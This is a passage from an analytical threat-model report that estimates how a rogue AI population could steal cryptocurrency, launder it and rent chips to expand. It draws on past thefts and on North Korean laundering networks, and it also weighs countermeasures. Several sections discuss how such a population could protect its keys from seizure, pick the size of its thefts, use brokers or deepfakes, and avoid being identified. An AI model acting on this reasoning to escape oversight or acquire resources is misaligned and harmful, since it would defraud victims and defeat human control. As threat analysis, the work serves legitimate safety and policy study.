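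Reinforcement learning also works better on scattered chips, because many machines can attempt tasks separately and send back the results. In 2025, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, on machines spread around the world. A rogue population might do something similar with an open-weight model for much less than $205 million. It would still need well-designed tasks and a reliable way to grade the answers, which are harder to buy than chips.

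### More copies of an existing model

Running more copies of an open-weight model avoids most of these difficulties. A population can rent one server, run some copies on it, and rent another when it has more work. The servers don't need fast links to each other, and if a seller closes an account, the population loses only the copies running on that account. The largest open-weight models need several chips in one server, but one such server is still a small purchase.

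Copies are also cheaper than the earlier examples assumed, because one chip can serve many agents at once. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* estimated in September 2026 that running open-weight models on rented chips cost $0.12–0.35 per million tokens written, if the chips were always fully used. An agent writing 50 tokens a second around the clock would produce about 130 million a month, at a cost of $16–45. Ten thousand agents would cost at most about $450,000 a month.

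Real agents would cost more because they read long files and previous messages as well as write, and because chips are rarely busy all the time. If the true cost were five times Ornn's upper figure, 10,000 agents would cost about $2.3 million a month, roughly a tenth of the rent for 10,000 H100s. $60 million would then run them for more than two years.

A rogue AI population may not need a record theft. If thousands more copies of an existing model are enough for serious harm, a theft in the tens of millions could pay for them. Hundreds of millions would matter more to a population that wants to train a much better model, but training one requires the kind of computing that is hardest to buy anonymously.

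Copies are worth paying for only while they have useful work to do. Ten thousand agents could search for flaws in ten thousand contracts or write to ten thousand people. But they might add little to a task that one agent can't do, especially if they all fail at the same step. Some jobs also have steps that must happen in order, and extra agents can't shorten a week spent waiting for a seller to reply.

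### Whether AI labor removes the bottleneck

One counterargument is that a population with many capable agents needs to buy less. The agents could design better training methods, find cheaper suppliers and write the population's software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. McCandlish expects AI to speed up research on algorithms, so models could improve faster even without much larger training runs. On this view, agents remove the main limit on turning money into AI progress, which was the supply of skilled labor.

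But the agents themselves run on chips. Unlike a human researcher, each extra AI researcher thinks using chips that could otherwise run experiments, and it needs more chips to test its ideas. Anthropic attaches the condition "given enough compute" to its forecast that AI could eventually build its own successor. McCandlish stresses the gains from algorithms but also says that computing remains an important basis for AI research.

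Better algorithms may also be less useful to a population with few chips. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses methods whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. In Davidson's invented example, a method makes a run of 10²⁰ operations only 1.1 times as efficient, but makes one of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. Davidson thinks such methods do little to slow progress at AI companies, given how he guesses the companies measure it. But a rogue population limited to small runs would gain less from them, and it might throw out a good idea that looked useless in a small test.

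AI labor therefore does most to increase how much money the population could put to use when the work mainly needs many capable agents, such as writing software or searching for flaws. It helps much less with training a new model, because the population would soon have more researchers than experiments it could afford to run. Agents could also negotiate with a thousand chip sellers at once, which no small human gang could do, but the sellers could still refuse.

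### The maximum useful spending rate

These limits can be combined into the most a population can usefully spend in a month:

u = p₁ × min(a₁, b₁) + p₂ × min(a₂, b₂) + …

The terms each stand for one kind of purchase, such as chips or human labor. In each term, p is the monthly price of one unit, a is the number of units sellers will supply, and b is the number the population can put to good use. If sellers offer 2,000 chips but the population has work for 500, only the rent for 500 counts.

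The population's actual useful spending is the smaller of u and the cash it has. If laundering is slow, the available cash limits spending. Once more money arrives than the population can use, u becomes the limit, and further theft doesn't increase useful spending for the time being.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a newly rich population can rent 500 H100s in the first month. It finds more sellers and earns their trust, so the number doubles every month until it reaches 10,000, the most it can rent without raising serious questions. It has enough work for all of them. Renting one H100 costs about $2,150 a month, so the population's useful monthly spending rises from $1.1 million in the first month to $21.5 million in the sixth.

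The rogue AI population would spend about $55 million in the first six months and about $184 million in the first year, whether it started with $184 million or $1 billion. It would need more than four years to spend $1 billion usefully. If its plan required spending $20 million a month, it could not begin before the sixth month, however much it had stolen.

The answer depends heavily on a and b. If the population had work for only 10,000 agents, it could spend about $2.3 million a month, and $1 billion would last 36 years. If a front company persuaded one large supplier to rent it 29,000 linked H100s immediately, the population could spend $62 million a month on the training run, or $205 million over 100 days.

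## Stolen funds left unspent, and seizure years later

A rogue AI population that stole more coins than it could launder or usefully spend would have to leave the rest untouched, perhaps for years. Human thieves have done this with huge amounts of bitcoin, and the value of their holdings multiplied in the meantime. In the three best-known cases, though, the US government ended up with most of the coins.

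| Theft | Bitcoin taken | Value at the theft | Value at the seizure or its announcement | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silk Road, September 2012 | about 50,000 | about $0.6 million | $3.36 billion (November 2021) | 157% |
| Bitfinex, August 2016 | 119,754 | $71 million | $4.5 billion (February 2022) | 112% |
| LuBian, December 2020 | about 127,000 | $3.5 billion | about $15 billion (October 2025) | 35% |

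Silk Road was an online black market, used mainly by drug dealers. A flaw in its payment system let James Zhong withdraw many times what he had deposited. Fortune (2023) puts bitcoin's price then at about $12, so his haul was worth roughly $600,000. In August 2017 bitcoin split into two currencies, and holders received an equal number of the new coin, Bitcoin Cash. Zhong exchanged his for about 3,500 more bitcoin, according to the IRS announcement *Historic $3.36 billion cryptocurrency seizure and conviction in connection with Silk Road* (2022). Those extra coins were worth about $230 million by the time agents searched his house.

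Ilya Lichtenstein hacked the cryptocurrency exchange Bitfinex in August 2016 and sent 119,754 bitcoin to a wallet he controlled. Fortune (2022) gives their official value as $71 million at the time of the theft and $4.5 billion in February 2022. Over those years, Lichtenstein laundered about 25,000 of the coins through a complicated process. The IRS's *Two arrested for alleged conspiracy to launder $4.5 billion in stolen cryptocurrency* (2022) reports that the other 94,000 or so stayed in the original wallet.

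LuBian was a Chinese bitcoin mining operation, once the sixth largest in the world. US prosecutors allege that Chen Zhi, chairman of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group, used it to launder the proceeds of online scams that relied on forced labor. Chen denies the charges. *China’s watchdog accused US government of $15B Bitcoin theft* (Danh, 2025) dates the theft from LuBian to 29 December 2020. The theft went unreported for years, and nobody moved the coins until June 2024, when they were transferred to new wallets, according to Bloomberg's *US’s Mysterious $15 Billion Crypto Haul Faces Questions in Court* (2026).

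### How investigators get the keys

Police can trace stolen bitcoin to a wallet, but they cannot move it without the private key. Many wallets can rebuild that key from a seed phrase, a series of apparently random words, according to the Justice Department's *Verified Complaint In Rem* (2025) against the LuBian coins. Once investigators have the key or the phrase, they need to send the coins to an address they control, because the thief may have another copy.

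Authorities can seize stolen coins without the private key if a company has frozen them, as Circle did with the Binance stablecoins described in Thompson's *DOJ Seeks Forfeiture of $1.1B in USDC Tied to Binance Hack* (2026). The thieves don't have to appear in court. On 11 March 2026, a federal judge in Washington gave the government other frozen cryptocurrency that North Korean hackers had allegedly stolen. Mealey's *Forfeiture Order Issued In Suit Over Alleged North Korean ‘Cryptocurrency Heist’* (2026) reports that this was a default judgment, which a court can issue when nobody contests the claim.

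Lichtenstein kept his private keys in a cloud storage account. Investigators obtained its contents with a search warrant, and on 31 January 2022 they decrypted a file that listed 2,000 addresses and their keys. They moved the coins the next day, according to The Block's *US government seizes $3.6 billion in bitcoin tied to 2016 hack*. His laundering probably helped them find him, since some of the money ended up in financial accounts that he and his wife, Heather Morgan, controlled. If so, he lost the rest of the coins because he had spent about a fifth of them.

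Zhong kept his keys at home. GigaLaw's *Justice Department Seizes 50,000 Bitcoin After Theft Obtained on Silk Road* (2022) says he had seemingly alerted the authorities to his large holding a few years earlier. On 9 November 2021, agents searched his house in Gainesville, Georgia. They found devices in an underground floor safe and a small computer under blankets in a popcorn tin in a bathroom closet. They recovered 50,491 of the roughly 53,500 bitcoin he had gained from the theft and the currency split from these devices. He surrendered about 1,000 more the following year.

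### How the LuBian coins reached the US government

Nobody outside the US government has established how it got the keys to the LuBian coins. The Justice Department's *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced-Labor Scam Compounds*, published on 14 October 2025, announced that 127,271 bitcoin were already in US custody. The prosecutors' complaint lists the 25 addresses that held the coins in December 2020 and states that Chen kept the seed phrases. It describes how the coins reached the government's wallets in two sentences, without naming anyone who moved the coins.

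Chen's seed phrases probably don't explain how the government got control of the coins. If a thief sent the coins to new addresses in 2020, the old phrases would no longer have given access to them. In that case, the government must have either got the keys from whoever controlled the new wallets or controlled those wallets from the start.

A Chinese state cybersecurity agency argues that the US was behind the theft. Caixin's *China Suggests U.S. Role in $15 Billion Bitcoin Hack* (2025) reports that the agency found the hackers had exploited a weakness in how LuBian's software generated random numbers. Keys made from predictable numbers can be guessed. Bloomberg's *China Accuses US of Orchestrating $13 Billion Bitcoin Hack* (2025) reports that the agency also treats the quiet, delayed movement of the coins as a sign of a government operation. That is weak evidence, because two individual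 thieves, Zhong and Lichtenstein, also left most of their coins alone for years.

Another theory is that a well-meaning hacker took the coins and gave them to the US. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs told Bloomberg that it was still unclear whether this was a hack, an internal theft or a government operation. Prosecutors have declined to explain. Former prosecutors think this is justified, since revealing investigative methods could spoil future investigations.

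### Courts and rival claims

On 10 March 2026 Chen's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the LuBian case and to make the government explain how it seized the coins. Prosecutors replied that he had no standing to ask. Later that month, Setty (2026) reported in *Judge Says 9/11 Claimants Can Pursue Alleged Iranian Bitcoin* that a New York federal court had let hundreds of people injured in the September 11 attacks pursue the coins, which they say belong to Iran. Prosecutors call the connection to Iran tenuous. The seizure also raised hopes among scam victims, who have struggled to recover anything, according to ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists.

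The Bitfinex coins have caused a similar dispute. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (4 April 2025), the judge awarded Bitfinex no restitution and sent all claims to a separate proceeding. Bitfinex wants the stolen coins back, but some former customers say they were the real owners. After the theft, Bitfinex had cut every account by about 36% and given customers a token for each dollar they lost, which they could redeem for a dollar or exchange for shares. But by February 2022, each dollar's worth of stolen bitcoin had grown to $63, so the disputed gain is large.

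None of this helps the thief, who lost the money on the day of the seizure.

### Crossing a threshold without another theft

The growth rate for Bitfinex follows from the two valuations and the 5.52 years between them:

growth per year = (4,500 ÷ 71)^(1/5.52) − 1 ≈ 1.12, or 112%

In 2016 a thief who sold all the Bitfinex coins and paid 20% in fees would have had $57 million, short of the $60 million threshold used in earlier examples. By February 2022 the untouched coins alone were worth 60 times that threshold. In Zhong's more extreme case, the coins were worth less than three times the median hack in the first half of 2026 when he stole them, so a list of large thefts would have left him out for years. Yet they passed $60 million once a bitcoin cost $1,200, and the price has stayed above that since 2017.

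Bitcoin grew less than 5% a year between February 2022 and early December 2026, when one coin cost $46,674. At 112% a year it would have cost about $1.4 million, so it would be a mistake to use that rate as a forecast. The LuBian coins fell in value from about $15 billion in October 2025 to roughly $9 billion in March 2026, and to $5.9 billion at the December price. From the theft to that date, their value grew only 9% a year.

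Bitcoin also has less room to grow than it had in 2016. Going by the ticker on CoinLab's *US court forfeits $674K in crypto tied to investment scam* (2026), all bitcoin was worth about $1.2 trillion in November 2026. Another 63-fold rise would bring that to about $78 trillion, more than twice the yearly output of the US economy. The three cases are famous partly because the thieves held a coin that boomed. Someone who stole a token that later became worthless would have gained nothing by waiting, and stablecoins aren't meant to gain value.

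After a modest theft, a population holding $6 million in bitcoin would reach $60 million in about three years if the bitcoin's value grew 112% a year, but would need about 26 years at 9%.

Even at the higher rate, waiting is often a poor choice. The population in earlier examples, which grew by 10% a month, would more than triple in a year, so it would do better to spend its money on more copies than to hold bitcoin. With a 5% chance of destruction each month, a population also has only about a 3% chance of lasting as long as Lichtenstein kept his coins, which reduces the 63-fold gain to an expected gain of about twofold. Waiting makes more sense if the population cannot yet launder or use the coins, or if it can hide a few copies so well that its monthly risk is much lower.

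### What changes while the coins sit still

A blockchain keeps its records permanently, so a thief can't erase old mistakes, and investigators can apply new tracing methods to old transfers. When Zhong robbed Silk Road in 2012, the tracing company Chainalysis did not yet exist. Investigators found his coins nine years later, which US officials credited to "state-of-the-art cryptocurrency tracing" and ordinary police work.

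By the time prosecutors charged Lichtenstein, the legal deadline for charging him with the hack had passed. They could still charge him with laundering because he had continued it for years, so he might have been safer from prosecution if he had never touched the coins. But the government could still confiscate the coins after that deadline.

New legal claims can also appear while a thief waits. In March 2026 plaintiffs led by "Noah Doe", a pseudonym, sued in New York to claim dormant bitcoin wallets as lost or abandoned property. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), the plaintiffs say they reported the wallets to the New York police, sent notices to the owners through the bitcoin blockchain and gave them 90 days to respond. A victory would give the plaintiffs legal ownership but not the private keys. If a thief later sent the coins to an exchange, the exchange might still have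 to hand them over to the plaintiffs.

Changes to a blockchain's rules can help or hurt a thief holding stolen coins. The 2017 split made Zhong richer, but in July 2016 Ethereum's users adopted new rules that took about 3.6 million stolen ether from a thief. In 2025 Jameson Lopp and other bitcoin developers proposed that the network eventually reject older signatures, which a future quantum computer might be able to forge. A thief with coins at an old type of address would then have to move them in time or lose the use of them, and moving them would show anyone watching that somebody still had the keys.

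The keys may also become less safe. If the Chinese agency is right about the flaw at LuBian, anyone who understood it could have taken the coins. A thief's wallet software might have a similar flaw, and a long wait gives investigators and other thieves more time to find it.

### Keys that belong to an AI

A rogue AI population has no home to search, but it does have to store its keys on machines that somebody owns. Investigators got Lichtenstein's keys from a cloud storage account, and they could get an AI's keys the same way if they knew which account to ask for.

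Encryption would protect an AI less well than it protects a careful person, who can memorize a password. Agents that unlock a file without human help must keep the password, or some way to get it, on machines they can reach. Investigators who copied enough of those machines would have both the file and the password. They could also run a captured agent repeatedly from the same starting point, trying a different way each time to make it reveal the keys. But they couldn't offer it a shorter prison sentence in exchange for coins they hadn't found.

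Extra copies of the keys would make a seizure harder. In the Bitfinex case, nobody moved the coins between the day investigators decrypted the file and the day they emptied the wallet. A population with copies on several machines might notice that one machine had stopped responding and move the coins within minutes, so investigators would have to empty the wallet almost as soon as they found a key.

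Every copy of the AI that holds the key to the stolen coins could spend them by itself. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance per year of leaking the key or spending the coins early, independently of the others. With ten such copies, the coins have about a 58% chance of remaining untouched for five and a half years. With 100 copies, the chance is about 0.4%. But copies of the same model might not act independently, since they could all find the same argument for waiting convincing, or all change their minds at once.

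The population could use a wallet that needs several keys for each transfer, as Bybit did. No copy could then spend the coins early on its own, and investigators who found one key could not seize them. However, if police or cloud providers shut down too many of the copies that held the keys, the survivors could never spend the coins.

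## How an AI thief would differ from North Korea

Investigators blame North Korea for every theft in the earlier ranking, so they are evidence of what a state can do with stolen coins. A rogue AI population might match the state's hackers, but it would have no territory, citizens or embassies. If North Korea's laundering depends on those, an AI thief would keep less of the same haul and take longer to launder it.

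### What the state supplies

North Korea protects its hackers from arrest. *North Korean operatives stole $2 billion last year* (Gerut, 2026) describes a related scheme in which North Koreans use false identities to get remote jobs at American companies. At least nine Americans have gone to prison since 2025 for helping them, but two North Koreans charged in one of the cases remain at large.

The state also has people in many countries. Before publishing *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), which tracks sanctions on North Korea, warned 35 countries about North Korean workers on their soil. (DPRK stands for North Korea's official name.)

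MSMT's *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) traces TraderTraitor to a team that North Korea's main foreign intelligence agency formed in 2016 or 2017 to steal cryptocurrency. A university in Pyongyang supplies the agency with graduates. An AI population could copy its own best agents instead of training recruits, so it would need such a university less than it would need the contacts North Korea has built up since it formed the team.

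North Korea also loses little when investigators identify it, because it is already under heavy sanctions. MSMT calls it "highly risk-acceptant". A rogue population that depends on nobody looking for it would lose much more from being identified.

### The people behind the cash-out

According to MSMT, the thieves had turned all of the Bybit money into ordinary currency by September 2025. "All" presumably leaves out the $110 million that Global Ledger counted as frozen or recovered. The other $1.35 billion, over a little more than seven months, is about $185 million a month. That is nearly 15 times the $12.5 million a month that an AI population would need to cash out to have $60 million after six months. MSMT's claim is the best public evidence of how much brokers can handle, although MSMT attributes it only to an unnamed member government.

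A few brokers handled large parts of the sum. One in Hong Kong had helped cash out more than $100 million by April 2025, and one in Russia cashed out at least $60 million, some of it from Bybit. *North Korean Crypto-to-Fiat Activity* (Owen and També, 2026), a study based on 25 interviews, reports that the launderers were often Chinese nationals who worked around the clock.

Some of these relationships have lasted for years. 38 North's *A Focus On “Cashing Out”* (2026) recounts the US case against Sim Hyon Sop, who represented a North Korean bank in Dubai. Prosecutors say he worked with two traders, Wu Huihui in China and Cheng Hung Man in Hong Kong, to launder stolen coins and pay in dollars for goods that North Korea wanted. The US sanctioned Sim in April 2023, but the two traders were reportedly still converting stolen coins that October. MSMT says its members gave China the names of several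 brokers, including these two, and that China did not indicate it had acted.

The US is still sanctioning new people for helping North Korea. *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* (Greig 2026) reports that on 28 October 2026, the day before the Binance theft, the US sanctioned two Russians it accuses of laundering millions for North Koreans working abroad.

Launderers also need ordinary people to open accounts at exchanges. Anyone can buy an account holder's login details, but an exchange that becomes suspicious may ask the holder to copy gestures in front of a camera. Owen and També explain that launderers therefore pay more for holders who stay available. A convincing deepfake might replace such a person, which would help an AI thief in particular.

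A theft in March 2024 shows what can happen to skilled thieves without this network. According to MSMT, people who were probably North Korean IT workers stole $62.5 million in ether from Munchables, a blockchain game. They cashed out $6,220 and returned the rest the next day. The bridges they tried limited each transfer to 3 ether, so moving everything would have taken about 5,800 transfers. The blockchain's own bridge had no limit but made users wait 14 days. Software could have automated the transfers, but faster transfers would not have raised the limits, which reflected how little money the bridges had available.

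An AI population good at finding flaws in code might have the same problem. The Munchables thieves took slightly more than the $60 million the chip order would cost, but ended up with almost nothing.

### What an AI would not need

The population could skip much of this network if its suppliers accepted cryptocurrency. North Korea has tried the same in the stablecoin deals mentioned earlier.

MSMT's details of those deals are only weak evidence of direct purchases. North Korea was the buyer in two of them. It tried to pay for Russian fuel in 2024 and intended to buy an armored vehicle for nearly $1 million in 2025. In the other three it was the seller. A customer in Laos paid partly in USDT for military communications equipment, a buyer in Sudan agreed to pay more than $10 million for air-defense missiles, and a North Korean agent hoped to sell gold for about $300 million. These cases show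 that some traders will accept stablecoins even for contraband, but not that North Korea has completed a large purchase with them.

38 North expects North Korea to use direct payment more often. An AI population could buy what it needs more easily than North Korea can, because computing is legal to sell and arrives over the internet. It would still face the sellers' questions and the risk of frozen funds described earlier.

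AI agents draw no salaries, but this is a smaller advantage than it seems because they cost money for every hour they run. North Korea's IT workers also send most of their pay home, and foreign helpers can be cheap. Gerut reports that Matthew Knoot of Nashville received $15,100 for about a year of running a "laptop farm", a house full of company computers that North Koreans operated from abroad.

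That running cost also makes waiting harder. In 2022, North Korea still held $170 million in unlaundered coins, some stolen as early as 2017, according to 38 North. It could leave the coins untouched because it had other income and didn't need them to survive. An AI population could wait that long only if it had another way to pay for its computing.

### What would be harder

A broker who receives stolen coins can simply keep them. The victim of such a fraud can't sue, but North Korea can at least offer more business. Suppose a broker receives coins in equal batches and charges a share d of each. After each batch, there is a probability p that another will follow. A cheating broker keeps one whole batch and loses the client, while an honest one earns the fee on an average of 1/(1 − p) batches. Honesty therefore pays if:

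d ÷ (1 − p) ≥ 1, or p ≥ 1 − d

To stay honest, a broker charging a 20% fee must expect at least an 80% chance of another batch, and one charging 2% must expect at least a 98% chance. North Korea steals every year, so it can plausibly offer those odds. An AI population with only one haul can't offer them once its coins start to run out. It could send small batches to limit the damage from any one betrayal, but the broker would still be tempted to steal the last few.

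North Korea can also deal with brokers face to face. MSMT describes a North Korean in Cambodia who regularly met an official of Huione Pay, a payment company, in person. Online criminals who lack such contacts use escrow, in which a third party oversees a deal between strangers. Owen and També report that the tracing company Elliptic followed coins from the 2024 WazirX theft into escrow deals at two Chinese-language marketplaces. An AI could use such marketplaces too, but it would have to trust the marketplace instead of the broker. The messaging service Telegram removed one of the two, Huione Guarantee, in May 2025.

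The population's servers would be another weakness. North Korea also uses servers in other countries, and Dutch authorities have disrupted some criminal services it relied on, but its hackers kept working because they were elsewhere. An AI population runs on its servers, so each server police seized would stop some of its members.

A theft traced to an AI could also provoke a stronger response than another North Korean theft. This is conjecture, because no government has yet faced one. The response to North Korea gives a baseline:

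- The US Treasury moved on 6 November 2026 to cut a Seychelles-based exchange off from American finance. Reddy (2026), in *US blacklists Seychelles-based crypto exchange over North Korean laundering*, reports that it had handled at least $16.7 billion in transactions linked to crime.
- The State Department asked other governments to enforce existing sanctions, and South Korea considered adding its own but had not decided, according to The Korea Times' *US calls for coordinated action against N. Korean cyber threats* (2026).
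- The Justice Department acted against a second North Korean hacking campaign, called FaceStealer, on the day it announced its authority to seize Binance money (Reddy, 2026, *US moves to disrupt North Korean crypto theft*).

Governments could respond to an AI thief with additional measures that would not affect hackers in Pyongyang, such as requiring data centers to search for copies of the model. China might also cooperate more readily, since it would have no ally to protect.

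But investigators would first have to realize that the thief was an AI. White judged North Korea "very likely" to be behind the Binance theft before tracing companies had published anything, and an AI thief might benefit if people blamed North Korea for its theft too. Tracing companies look for more specific evidence, including how thieves fund their wallets and make test transfers, so the mistake might not last.

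### One large theft or many small ones

North Korea has been moving toward fewer and larger thefts, which suits a thief that can withstand being identified. The Korea Times' *N. Korea ramps up cybertheft following $2.3 bil. crypto haul* (2025) reports Chainalysis's finding that North Korea stole a record $2.02 billion in 2025, 51% more than the year before, in fewer attacks.

A population that wants to stay unnoticed might prefer small thefts, but they bring in little. MSMT lists 31 thefts that it attributes to North Korea in 2024:

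| Size of theft | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Over $200 million | 3 | $833 million |
| $10–55 million | 11 | $309 million |
| Under $10 million | 17 | $49 million |

The 17 small thefts together would not have paid for the $60 million chip order, even before fees. Half of the 31 thefts were of $5 million or less.

Small thefts are not necessarily safer either. Suppose a single $60 million theft has a 30% chance of exposing the population. Twelve thefts of $5 million are safer only if each has less than about a 3% chance of exposing it, assuming the risks are independent. In practice, one mistake can connect several thefts. White notes that Elliptic linked a wallet used in the Binance theft to the Bitget theft about a month earlier.

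Very small thefts would each attract less attention, but an AI population would need about 270 thefts of median size to steal $60 million. Carrying them all out within six months would more than double the number of hacks worldwide, judging by the first half of 2026, and somebody would probably notice. Spreading them over five years would add only 27 every six months, which could easily pass for an ordinary rise.

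At the 5% monthly risk of destruction used earlier, however, the population would have only about a 5% chance of lasting five years. For an even chance, the monthly risk would have to fall to about 1.1%. Small thefts make sense for a population that can hide that well, but one that expects to be found soon has more reason to gamble on a large theft.

### Working with criminals or a state

The population could get the contacts it lacks from human criminals, and the laundering market is large enough to absorb its money. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports Chainalysis's estimate that Chinese-language networks laundered $16.1 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. Another $60 million would add less than 0.4% to that total.

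These networks already serve very different clients. Lawfare's *The World's Underground Bankers* describes how Chinese underground bankers laundered more than $50 million for a ring led by members of the Sinaloa drug cartel, and says the same infrastructure serves cybercriminals and sanctioned governments. Bankers used to such clients might not check whether a new client is human.

Lower-level helpers may care more about who they work for. Investigators told Owen and También that account holders usually want to quit once they learn they are working for North Korea. Nobody knows whether they would react the same way to an AI.

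North Korea's hackers have found criminal partners. MSMT reports that one group has rented ransomware, software that locks victims' files until they pay, from the Russian gang Qilin since early 2025. Another appears to work with Play, a gang that doesn't offer its tools openly. Technical skill can evidently get a newcomer into such partnerships, and skilled AI agents could offer that too.

A partner would want a share, though. If laundering costs 20% and the partner takes half of what remains, the population must steal $150 million to end up with $60 million, assuming nobody freezes any of it. If the partner takes three quarters, it must steal $300 million, which is more than the Drift theft.

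The partner could also betray the population for a reward, like the one Bybit offered to people who helped recover its money. The agents would have some leverage, since they could keep records of the partner's crimes and send them to the police. But a partner who had already taken the money and moved somewhere safe might not care.

A state could offer more than criminals can, including brokers, diplomats and a data center that foreign police can't raid. But it could also switch the data center off, so an AI population running there would be under the state's control. The state would also have little reason to share the money. If it only wants AI's help with stealing, it can use ordinary models. MSMT reports that TraderTraitor has already obtained accounts for ChatGPT and the Chinese model DeepSeek.

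## Three thefts worked through to the threshold

Suppose a rogue AI population steals $100 million, $1.5 billion or $6.3 billion. The first would be a good result for a thief exploiting a flaw in code, and the other two match Bybit and Binance respectively. The stock threshold is $150 million in hand, enough to rent about 23,000 H100s for three months at the late-November price of $2.95 an hour. The flow threshold is spending $20 million a month for a year, enough to rent about 9,300 H100s for the whole year at the same price.

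### Values for each theft

The table gives values for each factor in the earlier formula for spendable money. The low case is bad for the thief and the high case is good.

| Factor | Low | Middle | High | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, $100 million theft | 45% | 20% | 3% | Binance's share, a guess in between, Bybit's early share |
| Frozen, $1.5 billion theft | 45% | 8% | 3% | Binance's share, Bybit's frozen and recovered money, Bybit's early share |
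| Frozen, $6.3 billion theft | 53% | 45% | 27% | Issuers freeze all of Binance's stablecoins, as many as they really did, or half |
| Sale price compared with the theft | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 | Binance's coins by December, a modest fall, no fall |
| Fees | 60% | 20% | 2% | A criminal partner takes half after a 20% fee, the fee alone, dealers' fees at Binance |
| Cashed out per month, before fees | $5 million from month 4 | $40 million from month 2 | $185 million from day 5 | One willing broker (a guess), Ronin's pace into a mixer, Bybit's average pace |

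The last row determines the share laundered. Brokers can launder only a limited amount each month, so at the same pace they launder a much smaller share of a larger theft.

Estimates of the frozen share of the Bybit loss differ. Bybit's later figures, reported by AAP, are $48.4 million recovered and $30.5 million frozen, together about 5% of the loss, while Global Ledger's figures come to 8%. A modest fall in the sale price is a reasonable middle value because prices can drop quickly. Morris (2025) noted in *North Korean hackers pull off the biggest heist of all time* that the Bybit haul had already lost value five days after the theft.

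The high pace has better support than the other two. Crowdfund Insider's *North Korea’s Crypto Theft Machine Shows No Signs of Slowing* gives Elliptic's estimate that the thieves laundered more than $1 billion of the Bybit money within six months, an average of at least $167 million a month. But North Korea relied on brokers that an AI population would lack. No known thief has combined that speed with fees of 2%, so the high case is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

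### Spendable money over time

Each cell gives spendable money in millions of dollars, with the share laundered in brackets.

| Theft and case | One week | Three months | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million, low | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) | 13 (100%) |
| $100 million, middle | 0 (0%) | 58 (100%) | 58 (100%) |
| $100 million, high | 12 (13%) | 95 (100%) | 95 (100%) |
| $1.5 billion, low | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) | 42 (21%) |
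| $1.5 billion, middle | 0 (0%) | 64 (6%) | 736 (74%) |
| $1.5 billion, high | 12 (0.8%) | 512 (36%) | 1,426 (100%) |
| $6.3 billion, low | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) | 42 (6%) |
| $6.3 billion, middle | 0 (0%) | 64 (3%) | 736 (30%) |
| $6.3 billion, high | 12 (0.3%) | 512 (11%) | 4,322 (96%) |

The two larger thefts leave the population with the same amount in every estimate except the high case after two years. A population that depends on a few brokers would gain nothing in the first two years from stealing four times as much. This might slightly underestimate the benefit of a larger theft, since it could attract more brokers.

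Even $12 million in the first week is a generous estimate. ForkLog reports that the Bybit thieves had turned 83% of the ether into bitcoin after 11 days, but Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, still expected them to start cleaning the coins through exchanges and brokers. Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) reports that three weeks after the Binance theft, Elliptic saw few signs that the thieves had turned anything into usable cash. They had not moved the 18,270 bitcoin they took directly from the exchange.

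### Which thefts cross which threshold

The $100 million theft never reaches the stock threshold. In the middle case, its coins would have to rise to 2.3 times their price at the time of the theft to reach it. The smallest theft that reaches $150 million with the same middle values is about $260 million, so a theft the size of KelpDAO's ($292 million) would just be enough.

Both larger thefts reach $150 million after about 5.7 months in the middle case, if the population spends nothing in the meantime, and after one month in the high case. In the low case they take six and a half years. At a 5% monthly risk of destruction, the population has about a 2% chance of lasting that long.

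The flow threshold also depends on how fast the population can put money to use. In the earlier example, its useful spending took until the sixth month to reach the limit of $21.5 million a month, the rent for 10,000 H100s. If it starts renting when the first cash arrives, the results are:

- After the $100 million theft, the limit on useful spending binds only while the population is finding sellers. The money then runs out in the eighth month in the middle case and the ninth in the high case, long before a full year of spending at $20 million a month.
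- After either larger theft, the population crosses the threshold at the end of month 18 in the middle case and month 17 in the high case. The limit on useful spending binds well before the money runs out. In the middle case, about $315 million is sitting idle after two years.
- In the low case, no theft crosses the flow threshold within two years, because the larger thefts bring in only $2 million a month after fees and the smallest brings in $13 million altogether.

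The most the population can usefully spend is barely above the $20 million a month that the flow threshold requires. If it could rent only 9,000 H100s without raising serious questions, it would spend $19.4 million a month and miss the threshold no matter how much it stole.

### Changing one factor at a time

The next table starts from the middle case of the $1.5 billion theft and changes a single factor to its low or high value.

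| Factor changed | Months to $150 million (low / high) | Cash after two years, $ million (low / high) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7 | 736 |
| Share frozen | 5.7 / 5.7 | 594 / 736 |
| Sale price | 5.7 / 5.7 | 662 / 736 |
| Fees | 10.4 / 4.8 | 368 / 902 |
| Cash-out pace | 40.5 / 1.2 | 84 / 994 |

Only the cash-out pace changes the result. With 20% fees and cash-out starting in the second month, the population has to cash out about $8 million a month to reach the stock threshold within two years, and about $15 million a month to complete a year of spending in that time. The second figure is 8% of the pace at which North Korea cashed out the Bybit money. The result for a large theft therefore depends on whether an AI could find a few reliable brokers, which is the part of the analysis with the least public evidence.

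**Faster freezing.** Issuers have limited room to improve on their response at Binance. If they had caught every stablecoin, the frozen share would have risen from 45% to 53%. For a haul with the same mix of assets, that increase would bring the thief below $150 million only if the theft was between about $380 million and $440 million, a range that includes Bitget's $388 million. Companies would have to freeze 86% of the $1.5 billion theft and 97% of the $6.3 billion theft to keep each below the stock threshold.

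Freezing coins later could do more. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* identifies three stages of laundering at which the money can still be frozen: when the thief exchanges it for bitcoin, exchanges it for a stablecoin, or cashes out at an exchange. Freezes at the last two stages make brokers more cautious, so they slow the cash-out as well as reducing the amount left.

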